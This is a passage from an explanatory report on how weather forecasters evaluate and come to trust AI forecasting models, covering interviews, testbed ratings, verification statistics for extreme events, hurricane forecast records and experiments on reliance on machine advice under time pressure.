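Some of the hopes rested on mistaken beliefs. Several forecasters thought AI tools keep learning from their errors while in use. Developers generally train a tool once and may retrain it occasionally, so it will repeat an error until they do. A forecaster who expects a tool to correct itself might trust it too much after it makes the same error twice. Another forecaster praised AI for being free of human bias, although human judgement enters through the training data, as it did when people sorted the storm images by hand.

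The most specific fear was that AI would miss extreme events because it had been trained on too few of them. A forecaster who had used machine learning for a master's degree said people could come to trust a tool that performs well on ordinary days, then rely on it in conditions outside its training data, where no physical laws constrain it. For extremes, this forecaster would trust a physics-based model over an AI model trained on only one example for the county. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports a later comparison on record-breaking heat, cold and wind that supports this worry.

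Some forecasters also feared that AI would replace them or push them out of the forecasting process, and others had only heard this fear from colleagues. Nearly all said they would use whatever improved the service to the public, and nobody opposed AI outright. Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Few public servants would tell an interviewer that they put their own job ahead of public safety, so the interviews can't show how much the fear affects what forecasters do.

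These interviews describe an earlier period. Even during the study, later participants had more experience with AI tools and expressed more reservations alongside their support. Global AI models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather came up mainly in the later interviews. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), launched its own operational suite of global AI models on 17 December 2025. A Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that the new models were not intended to replace the traditional ones, but this did not address the interviewed forecasters' worries about their jobs.

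### Do forecasters hold AI to a different standard?

Many researchers believe that forecasters hesitate to adopt AI because they can't see how it reaches its results. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues tested this idea with a survey at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, a facility where forecasters try experimental tools outside official operations (*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, 2025). The testbed has held a Spring Forecasting Experiment every year since 2000 (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*, 2025).

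The survey covered 133 forecasters, researchers and students who attended in 2021. They reported judging machine learning products by much the same criteria as other guidance. They cared most about knowing a product's limitations and when it might fail, according to NISS's *Exploring Trustworthy AI in Weather and Climate* (2025), a summary of a talk by McGovern. Priorities varied more among operational forecasters, researchers and academics than between machine learning and other guidance.

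Forecasters said they didn't demand more of machine learning than of traditional products, which suggests that opacity isn't the main obstacle. But they were answering general questions about what matters, and people who attend an experiment with new tools are probably more open to them than the average forecaster.

The priorities forecasters state also depend on how researchers ask about them. At the 2024 experiment, participants ranked knowing the developers as the least important factor in trusting global AI models. In the interviews by Cains and colleagues, information about the developers improved the assessments of 11 of 16 forecasters, partly because the team included people with operational experience. These findings are compatible, since a developer's reputation may rank last in a list of criteria and still influence a forecaster who reads about it on its own.

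### How forecasters rated global AI models

Rating actual forecasts is closer to forecasters' real work than answering questions about their criteria. *The 2024 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed Spring Forecasting Experiment* reports that more than 160 forecasters and researchers took part in that year's experiment. Maria Madsen and colleagues used the experiment to compare three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, with NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). All four models started from the same GFS analysis. Participants compared the models' seven-day forecasts of wind, temperature and pressure patterns with later GFS analyses, concentrating on areas of severe weather.

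McGovern reports that the GFS received the highest average rating. GraphCast's average was statistically indistinguishable from it, and the other two models' averages were lower. The GFS was the top-rated model on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on 4. Both forecasters and non-forecasters ranked the GFS first and GraphCast second.

According to McGovern's slides, participants favoured the GFS more often than it had the better objective scores, probably because they preferred its more realistic detail. As with AIFS, training an AI model on squared errors tends to smooth its output, which also improves its scores. The preference for detail is partly justified, because a model that smooths away strong winds aloft may understate the risk of severe storms. At seven days, however, much of the fine detail in any forecast will be in the wrong place. A forecaster deciding whether a region faces a risk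 next week should therefore give more weight to the objective scores, but smoothing matters when estimating how strong the winds could get.

*Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* (Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result a year later. The study hid the models' names from participants and included five AI models, again at seven days. Among forecasts that started from the GFS analysis, participants rated every AI model except Aurora above the GFS. Pangu-Weather, which had been rated below the GFS in 2024, was rated highest in that group.

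The evidence doesn't establish that hiding the names removed a prejudice against AI, because the weather, the participants and the set of models had also changed, and McGovern doesn't say whether participants in 2024 knew which model was which. The dislike of smooth output persisted when the names were hidden. Participants marked Aurora down for smooth fields and weak winds, so at least part of the preference for detail is a judgement about the forecast rather than about AI.

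The 2025 test also showed that an AI model's rating can depend on the analysis it starts from. Participants preferred GraphCast when it started from ECMWF's analysis, because it then placed large-scale weather features better. A forecaster comparing two AI products therefore needs to ask which analysis each one starts from. Among models started from ECMWF's analysis, ECMWF's AIFS received the highest rating, and most of the AI models rated about the same as ECMWF's physics-based model.

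Forecasters have also rated AI forecasts at the scale of individual thunderstorms. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) introduces StormScope, an AI model trained on observations rather than a physics-based model's output. In a five-week testbed, participants gave its forecasts a median quality score of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations. They clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, an AI imitation of the Warn-on-Forecast System, a physics-based storm model. They did not compare StormScope directly with the physics-based system, so it remains unclear which one forecasters would choose.

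All these ratings concern forecast quality. They show which output forecasters prefer when they can compare it with what happened, which is better evidence than the criteria forecasters say they use. But the ratings can't show whether a forecaster would change a warning because of that output.

### What explanations add

Aaron Hill, who develops machine-learning forecasts of severe weather, argues that explaining a model's predictions builds forecasters' trust, especially when the model uses the same weather conditions that they do. For example, his models learned that hail depends on wind shear and instability (how readily warm air rises) without being programmed to.

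The interviews partly support this view. Five of the seven forecasters who saw the hail tool trusted it more after learning its inputs, often because they used the same variables themselves. The other two didn't, partly because a list of inputs doesn't show how strongly the tool responds to each one. *NWS Forecaster Perceptions of New AI Guidance for Coastal Fog Prediction* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) also included analyses of what drove the model's predictions. One participant said that forecasters would struggle to trust a black box even with good verification, and needed "a bit of a peek under the hood".

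An explanation is most useful when it gives the forecaster something to check. Suppose the hail tool gives a 40% chance, and the explanation shows that high instability accounts for most of it. If a weather balloon has just found that the air is more stable than the tool assumed, the explanation gives her a specific reason to discount the 40%, when otherwise she would know only that it seemed high.

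But forecasters can come to trust a tool more just because its explanations sound familiar. An explanation may list instability and wind shear, as a forecaster's would, even if the tool combines them badly. None of these studies measured whether forecasters made better decisions with explanations than without them. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation contradicts their own understanding of the atmosphere, which would be a harder test than asking whether they like explanations that agree with it.

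Developers and forecasters may mean different things by "explainable". Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, asked more than 25 forecasters what this and similar terms meant to them. Preliminary results suggest that forecasters think about their own experience with a product, its interface and whether they could use it when talking to colleagues and emergency managers. The AI literature concentrates on technical properties of the model. A chart of which inputs mattered most might therefore satisfy a developer but not help a forecaster explain the forecast to a county official.

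### Hands-on practice and joint development

In a 2022 review for NOAA, Roebber listed staff's lack of training in AI as one of the obstacles to using it in the Weather Service. The forecasters Cains and colleagues interviewed wanted short training modules on each tool, and one science and operations officer thought the interview slides would be enough to start training staff. Others insisted on trying a tool on several cases. One complained that developers sometimes withhold experimental products, but accepted that early access to a bad product could mislead people.

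Testbeds are meant to resolve this conflict by letting forecasters practise where a mistake can't harm the public, but not all of them are ready for AI. NOAA set up its Hurricane and Ocean Testbed in 2021 without designing it for AI models. CIRA's *NSF AI-Ready Testbed for Tropical Cyclones* describes a project from August 2025 to July 2027 to plan the testbed's expansion to AI models. The National Hurricane Center was already consulting DeepMind's model for official forecasts in 2025, so its forecasters had to gain some of their experience with it during real storms.

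Harrison and colleagues also asked the 2021 testbed participants how much collaboration mattered at each stage of a product's development, and proposed a new process based on the answers. As McGovern outlines it, developers would begin by shadowing a shift or taking forecaster training. Forecasters would separate what a tool must do to be useful from what they would like it to do. The two groups would then set goals together, and developers would build a version for forecasters to evaluate. After the evaluation, the team might return to an earlier stage, which existing procedures tend to treat as a loss of progress. The proposal makes exceptions for developers whose ideas challenge normal practice, who may do better to build a prototype before involving forecasters.

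The evidence for joint development is mostly people's opinions of it. Harrison and colleagues measured how important participants thought collaboration was, and did not compare tools built with and without forecasters. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues that a product becomes more trustworthy when people at other local offices have contributed to it. Superficial contributions would then raise trust without improving the forecasts. Contributions are more likely to improve the forecasts if they change what the developers build. For example, a forecaster who joined the hail project early enough could point out that her office also warns for winter storms, and the developers could add winter cases to the training data before anyone had to interpret a 40% probability in February.

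## What past forecasts can prove about rare, extreme events

Developers can add winter cases to a hail tool's training data because winter storms come every year, but they can't do this for the worst storm in a century, when a wrong forecast would do the most harm. Nearly all of a tool's record comes from ordinary weather. Of the 40 hail days in the invented table, perhaps one or two had hail big enough to break roofs. Anyone judging how the tool will do on such a day has to rely on a handful of cases, or on days that were not much like it.

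### What 20 successes can prove

Suppose a flood tool has faced 20 extreme floods and predicted all of them. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate, the share it would miss over a very long run of such floods, could be well above zero. If the true miss rate is p and the floods are independent of one another, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians set an upper limit by finding the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

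(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A tool that misses 14% of extreme floods, or about one in seven, still has a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. A record of 20 floods without a miss therefore can't rule out a miss rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, though it doesn't show that the rate is probably that high.

| Extreme events without a miss | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---:|---:|
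| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 20 events would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. A town with one extreme flood a decade would need almost 600 years of perfect forecasts to lower the limit to 5%, so users have to pool floods from many rivers.

A record of no missed events also doesn't show how often a tool raises false alarms, since a tool that predicted an extreme flood every day would never miss one. A test that includes only disasters rewards models that predict disaster too often, a problem that McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) call the "forecaster's dilemma" in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases for weather models. For some hazards, they therefore also score the models on marginal days, when the weather came close to being extreme.

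### Related storms and shared training data

The 14% limit holds only if each flood was an independent test. Suppose the 20 floods came from five large storms that each flooded four rivers, and that a tool which predicts a storm correctly gets all four rivers right. The tool has then passed only five independent tests, and the limit rises to 45%. If results on rivers in the same storm are only partly linked, with a correlation of 0.5, the 20 floods count as roughly eight independent tests and the limit is about 31%.

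Hurricane records have the same weakness. The NHC issued 240 forecasts for only 13 Atlantic storms in 2025, according to its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). That is about 18 forecasts per storm, six hours apart, so a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm may repeat the error in many of them.

Records from different AI models can't simply be added together, because the models often train on the same data. Most global AI models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which understates the peak winds of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN, that had trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more recent analyses. Both still predicted winds that were too weak and closer to ERA5's than to those in the newer data. The resemblance doesn't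 prove that ERA5 caused the error, but forecasters shouldn't treat agreement between two such models on a moderate hurricane as independent confirmation.

Developers also have to divide the few extreme events on record between training and testing. Training on a storm can improve a model, but that storm is then no longer a fair test. McGovern and colleagues chose events from 2020 to 2024 because developers often leave those years out of training, though they acknowledge that some recent models train on the whole ERA5 archive. Frequent updates make the problem worse, because developers may replace a model before an extreme storm occurs to test it. Its successor then has to start a new record or be judged on old storms that may have been in its training data.

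### The hurricane record of 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes have one of the better records, because the NHC checks every official forecast against a reconstruction of the storm's path and strength. In 2025, the average track error of its Atlantic forecasts was 23 miles at 12 hours and 186 miles at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the five-day error was 115 miles, the lowest on record. For 2026, WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled up to 6 September. The table compares DeepMind's model with the official forecast, except for eastern Pacific intensity, where it compares the model with blends of several models.

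| Storms | DeepMind's track forecasts | DeepMind's intensity forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better at 12–72 hours | Worse at 12 and 96 hours, similar otherwise |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better at 48–120 hours | Generally behind the best blends |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to 6 September | Better, by up to 30% at five days | Similar |
| Isaias, October 2026 | Closer to the landfall site early on | Worse |

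The gap between DeepMind's model and some physics-based models is much wider. In preliminary Atlantic figures for 2025 reported by TechSpot, the average five-day track error was about 190 miles for DeepMind's model and 414 miles for the physics-based GFS. Gizmodo reported that the GFS's average five-day error exceeded 500 miles for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, because the model kept predicting a turn out to sea that didn't happen. According to slides from NOAA, DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the official ones or slightly better. The official five-day error for Melissa was about half the recent average.

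The longest test of the model is in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), a *Nature* paper by Alet, Andersson and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which summarises the paper, reports average three-day forecast errors of around 60 miles in position and 11 knots in wind speed. The extra day of lead time applies to intensity and the extent of strong winds as well as to track. Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who compiled much of the evidence in the table, co-wrote the paper with the model's developers. Their findings on track are still credible because Chalumeau and colleagues, who did not work on the *Nature* paper, also found that a DeepMind model located cyclones better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

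Little of this record covers the most dangerous situations. The 2026 figures up to September include no Atlantic hurricanes, because Isaias was the first of the season. But the tracks of the most violent storms are often easier to forecast. The NHC's track errors tend to fall as a storm's initial strength rises, and in 2025 they were low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa but much larger for the weaker storms Imelda and Fernand. An extremely damaging event may be fairly routine for one part of the forecast and very hard for another.

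Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 35 mph in a day, is often hard to forecast. It accounted for about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. The National Hurricane Center did not have DeepMind's model until the 2025 season, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the forecasters would do better when a storm suddenly strengthens near a coast.

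Isaias, a Category 2 hurricane, is only one more storm on which DeepMind's model disagreed with conventional models and was right. If a forecaster had thought it equally likely that the model is right in 50% or 70% of such disagreements, this one case would raise the probability that the rate is 70% only from 50% to 58%. The official forecast also wasn't unusually bad, since its 60-mile error about 40 hours before landfall was close to the NHC's 2025 average of 61 miles for Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours. Isaias drew attention to DeepMind's model, but the previous 18 months of forecasts are much better evidence that it predicts storm tracks well.

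### Did forecasters rely on the AI model too little?

If NHC forecasters had copied DeepMind's track forecasts in 2026, their five-day track errors would have been up to 30% smaller. This suggests they relied on the model too little, but several other explanations are possible.

A model can beat the official forecast because it has newer information. The NHC's 15:00 UTC forecast starts from the state of the storm at 12:00, but the GFS run that starts at 12:00 isn't ready until about 16:00. To make the comparison fair, the NHC takes the model's previous run and shifts its track to pass through the storm's observed position at 12:00. The NHC calls the result an "early" model, and it used an early version of this kind for DeepMind's model. Newer information therefore doesn't explain the gap between DeepMind's model and the official forecast, as long as forecasters received the model's output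 in time. Cangialosi and colleagues note that in 2025 some AI models weren't consistently available in time for routine use.

Forecasters in 2025 were also still testing the new models and didn't know which would turn out best. When several new models are compared over a season, the one with the best results has usually had some luck. A forecaster who gave DeepMind's model a modest weight in August 2025 was not relying on it too little, given what was known then. By the summer of 2026 the NHC had a season's results, which made a small weight harder to justify.

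The NHC also gives up some accuracy to keep its forecast steady. When a model's track jumps, forecasters usually move the official track only part of the way, in case the next run jumps back. If they moved it half the remaining distance every six hours, a real 100-mile shift would leave the official track 50 miles off after the first update and about 6 miles off after the fourth. Steadiness matters because emergency managers can plan around a track that drifts east for a day, but can't keep cancelling and reissuing an evacuation order as the track swings back and forth.

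Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi in September 2026, shows why this steadiness can matter. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts of where the storm would pass the islands jumped erratically before settling on an eastward shift. The official track moved east gradually. Franklin told WPLG Local 10 that the official forecast found the right track sooner and was more consistent about timing. Which forecast was better depends on whether the user cares about the average error or about how soon they could trust the forecast for their own island.

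AI models can be less jumpy than physics-based ones. Germany's weather service measured how often successive forecasts for the same time moved away from the eventual outcome instead of towards it. Göcke and colleagues found that its AI model, AICON, did this significantly less than its physics-based model for wind, humidity, pressure and rain. Those results cover routine weather in April 2026, so they don't contradict what happened with Lowell.

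Continuity probably accounts for part of the 30% gap, but nobody has shown how much. Researchers could find out by smoothing DeepMind's tracks as heavily as forecasters smooth the official one and then scoring both. If the smoothed tracks were still clearly more accurate, that would be good evidence that forecasters relied on the model too little. The 2026 results suggest that forecasters could have given the model more weight for tracks four and five days ahead. They don't suggest the same for intensity, because the HCCA blend was the most accurate intensity guidance that year.

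### Tests on unfamiliar and extreme weather

Researchers can test how an AI model handles unprecedented storms by removing similar storms from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet with and without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, even though it scored about as well on global weather as the version trained on all the data. Good everyday scores therefore didn't reveal the failure, a danger some forecasters raised in interviews.

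In the same study, however, when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so it had evidently learned from storms elsewhere. An AI model may therefore handle a region's first major hurricane better than a hurricane stronger than any on record.

A January 2025 snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast fits that pattern. It broke local snowfall records and had no close match in the training data of ECMWF's AIFS. According to Moldovan and colleagues, AIFS predicted the snow ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model, and both models forecast it correctly four days ahead. Heavy snow and the cold air and moisture that produce it are common elsewhere, so AIFS may have combined conditions it had learned from other places. But this is a single case that the developers chose themselves,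 and they compared the forecasts with a short-range snowfall forecast rather than measured snow.

Larger collections of extremes give mixed results. McGovern and colleagues compared AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On days with marginal temperatures, every AI model beat HRES. In the deadly 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only AIFS beat HRES at all lead times for the highest temperature, and none beat it for the overnight low. Overnight lows matter because people die when they can't cool down at night. In severe freezes, the models had trouble predicting the lowest temperatures at longer lead times. A utility planning for peak demand would have learned very little about either danger from the scores on marginal days.

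AIFS did well in the heatwave, but if McGovern and colleagues used the version trained on data up to 2022, the heatwave was in its training data.

For severe storms, the AI models generally outlined the area of an outbreak better than HRES but predicted too much risk on marginal days. For 98 cyclones that made landfall, they mostly predicted central pressure better than HRES in the Western Hemisphere but were uniformly worse at predicting wind speed in the Eastern Hemisphere. These were mainly older models that give a single forecast, so the results may understate what newer ensembles can do.

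Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For storms from 2025, FGN forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but it forecast them as too weak, and the spread of its forecasts didn't reliably match the true uncertainty. The location score covers only 41 of that year's 53 storms, because the researchers excluded storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts. Excluding storms that a model largely failed to predict can make its record look better. The test also included only cyclones that formed, so it couldn't count false alarms.

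FGN's weak winds seem to conflict with the NHC's finding that DeepMind's intensity forecasts were competitive in 2025, probably because the two tests used different products. Chalumeau and colleagues read wind speeds from FGN's maps of global weather, which have a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres and blur a hurricane's core. The cyclone model that DeepMind supplied to the NHC was also trained on the recorded strengths of nearly 5,000 historical storms. A user who takes winds from the global maps can't assume the NHC's favourable results apply to those winds.

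Other models' forecasts of cyclone strength have been worse. AIFS did well on tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were less accurate than a simple estimate from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that ECMWF introduced in August 2026. In tests on the 2025 season, it cut the intensity error to about a third, but it doesn't yet apply to the AI ensembles that hurricane forecasters mostly use. Low resolution is probably part of the problem, since ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at forecasting the intensity of Atlantic storms in 2025.

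Germany's forecasters reached similar conclusions from daily use. From September 2025, they compared AICON with other models and generally found its rain forecasts as good as those of ICON, the weather service's physics-based model. In a few extreme cases AICON underestimated the heaviest rain, but so did the other models. It also tended to underestimate strong winds. Göcke and colleagues don't report how many cases the forecasters examined, so it's unclear how often these weaknesses matter.

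Typhoon Sinlaku, a Category 5 storm in the western Pacific in April 2026, is one example of this weakness. AICON's track was more accurate than ICON's on 9 and 10 April, while the storm was still fairly weak. As the storm intensified over the next two days, AICON's track became less accurate than ICON's and at one point ran partly outside the range of the physics-based ensemble. Both models underestimated the typhoon's intensity, AICON by more. A forecaster who had come to prefer AICON on the first two days would have relied on the less accurate model when the storm became most dangerous.

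Across these tests, AI models are often good at predicting where an extreme event will happen but less good at predicting how severe it will be. Knowing this helps a forecaster more than a general warning that AI fails in extremes. The pattern has exceptions. Chalumeau and colleagues point to *TCBench* (2026), a cyclone benchmark by Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles did.

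### Why some users require physical consistency

When the record contains too few extremes, users may look for other grounds for relying on a model. One is physical consistency, which means that a forecast stays within known physical limits and its parts fit together. The version of AIFS that ECMWF ran before February 2025 often failed this test. Besides negative rainfall, it sometimes predicted more rain from convection (rising warm air, as in a thunderstorm) than rain in total, which is impossible. The developers fixed this by having the model predict a share and multiplying it by the total:

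convective rain = total rain × a share between 0 and 1

The limit on total rain also made the rain forecasts more accurate. When the developers retrained the new model without it, its rain forecasts were only about as good as the old version's. But they did not require AIFS to conserve mass or energy, so it can still break physical laws in less obvious ways.

Water managers feed weather forecasts into river models, which track water as it falls, soaks into the ground and runs off. If the rain, soil moisture and runoff in a forecast don't add up, the river model can end up with too much or too little water. Martin and Lin (2026) argue in *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* that AI weather models have had difficulty spreading into fields such as water management because they break fundamental physical laws. They interviewed 18 people, mostly meteorologists, so their evidence of what water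 managers require is indirect.

Physical laws also apply in storms stronger than any on record, so physics-based models have a basis for predicting unprecedented storms that purely learned models lack. This is a good reason to keep consulting physics-based models in unfamiliar weather, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that they did better than AI models on record-breaking extremes. Physics-based models can still be wrong, because they have to approximate processes too small for their grids. The GFS, which is physics-based, wrongly forecast that Melissa would head out to sea.

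A consistent forecast can also be inaccurate. In real cyclones, lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN reproduced this relationship almost as closely as ECMWF's analyses did, with a correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88, even though its storms were too weak. Checking wind against pressure would therefore not alert a forecaster to the error. Consistency checks are better at catching errors that look implausible. For example, in forecasts more than about three days ahead, AICON sometimes produces implausibly heavy rain at isolated coastal points, always the same ones. A hydrologist who knows about the fault can discard that rain before it reaches a river model.

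## What time pressure does to the use of machine advice

A hydrologist with a free hour can find and delete the false rain that AICON predicts on the coast. But when a possible tornado is ten minutes from a town, a forecaster may have only a minute to decide how much to trust a probability on her screen, which is too little time to compare models, read an explanation or look up similar storms.

### How experts decide in seconds

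In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they had decided what to do at difficult fires. The commanders had usually recognised the kind of fire they faced and known at once how to fight it. They rarely described comparing options.

Klein called his account of this the recognition-primed decision model. The expert matches the situation to a familiar pattern, which brings to mind the signs to watch, what should happen next and a usual response. The expert then imagines carrying out that response and acts if it seems to work. If they spot a flaw, they adjust the response or imagine the next one that comes to mind, and they stop at the first one that will do.

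A warning forecaster may work in the same way. She sees tight rotation at the rear of a storm, recognises a developing tornado and considers warning the area ahead of it. Then she pictures the storm over the next half hour. Storms like this often turn right, which would take the tornado outside that area, so she widens the area and issues the warning.

Considering one option at a time is fast, but it fails if the decision-maker recognises the wrong pattern. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed that people should trust this kind of intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Forecasters get that practice with ordinary thunderstorms, but hardly any with the worst storm of their career. Mental shortcuts also fail in emergency medicine, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues,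 2025) notes that researchers in that field have identified thirty ways this happens, such as looking only for evidence that supports the first diagnosis.

A high machine-generated probability on the map can draw a forecaster's attention to a storm and influence which pattern she sees in it. If the probability appears after she has chosen a response, it can instead prompt her to test that response again.

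### Too much reliance or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead a forecaster to warn for a harmless storm because the tool gave it an 80% chance of being dangerous, or to overlook a dangerous one because the tool didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

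Lack of time can lead forecasters to rely on machine advice too much or too little. A hurried forecaster may accept a probability because she can't check it, or fall back on the radar display she has used for years because she can't interpret the new tool's output. She may do the latter even if she has nothing against algorithms.

Warning forecasters have traditionally leaned towards the second error. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes storm-detection algorithms as "safety nets" that prompt forecasters to look at a storm again when time permits. Forecasters distrust these algorithms partly because of false detections and partly because they fear that colleagues will stop analysing the radar for themselves. The algorithms are most useful in a large outbreak, when a forecaster can't examine every storm,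 but that is also when she has the least time to look at their output.

Following advice more readily under time pressure can improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises an experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Those under time pressure tended to comply with the aid, and then matched or beat it. Complying more readily with an unreliable aid would do harm, so relying more on advice is a fault only if people also follow more of the bad advice.

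### What the experiments found

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course. Each worker practised on 15 cases and then judged 36 more with an AI prediction on screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight of the cases, the researchers replaced a correct AI prediction with a wrong one.

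The workers rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend implies a gain of about 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 27, so it is much clearer that extra time helped than how much it helped. The researchers had told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the predictions in the test were right. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people have good reason to trust a tool that has since become less accurate, as might happen when a hail tool is first used in winter.

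*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared advice given before a person's own answer with advice given after it. Participants, also recruited online, solved logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. In the groups under time pressure, a clock counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when it ran out, but participants could keep working.

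Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice first. Among people who answered first and could then revise, it rose from 36% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In their first experiment, with 159 participants, the rise was not significant even when the advice came first (51% to 56%). This is probably because each person worked both with and without time pressure, and people who had learned to hurry kept hurrying after the pressure was removed, which made the two conditions less distinct. The second experiment avoided this by keeping each person in one condition throughout.

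Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) seem to contradict these results in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. They were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to consider it.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people need time to move away from an initial answer, whoever supplied it, which would explain both results. Rushed participants kept the answer they started with, which was the AI's in Rastogi's study and their own in Cao's.

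The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people lack time to look at the evidence or time to think about the advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and had unlimited time to give their final one. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. People who look only briefly are less sure of their judgment and abandon it more easily. When the system was wrong, participants who had only been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, while those who had felt certain did so 7% of the time.

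| Experiment | What came first | What was short | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | AI's answer | Time for the whole decision | Followed 52% of planted errors instead of 33% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | AI's answer | Time for the whole decision | Over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Own answer | Time for the whole decision | No clear change in over-reliance |
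| Hua and colleagues | Own answer | Time to look at the evidence | Changed answers more often |
| Cao and colleagues | Own answer | Time to weigh the advice | Followed advice less |

Hua and colleagues expected the 2-second limit to make people accept more of the system's errors as well, but found no significant increase. This is only weak reassurance, because the system made just two errors at each time limit, and participants' accuracy on those errors fell by 44% after they saw the advice in the 2-second condition, compared with 31% in the 10-second condition.

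Two of the experiments also led to different conclusions about whether people should see the machine's advice before or after making their own judgement. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds each. When the aid's advice came first, time pressure hurt performance just as it did without an aid. When the advice followed the person's own inspection, time pressure did no measurable harm, which favours judging first. Swaroop and colleagues instead concluded that showing the advice first gave the better trade-off under pressure, because it saved time at similar accuracy.

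The difference probably comes from how the researchers handled time. Rieger and Manzey fixed the inspection time, so looking independently before seeing the advice didn't take any longer. Swaroop's participants set their own pace, and those who judged before seeing the advice took longer. Swaroop's scoring was also lenient, giving half a point for an inferior medicine, whereas a forecaster who follows bad advice and misses a tornado gets no partial credit.

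In both the luggage and the face experiments, people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hua's participants improved from 65% to 79% correct with the system's help, but the system was right 92% of the time, and they had been told so. They accepted most of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

### Emergency clinicians often decided before the advice arrived

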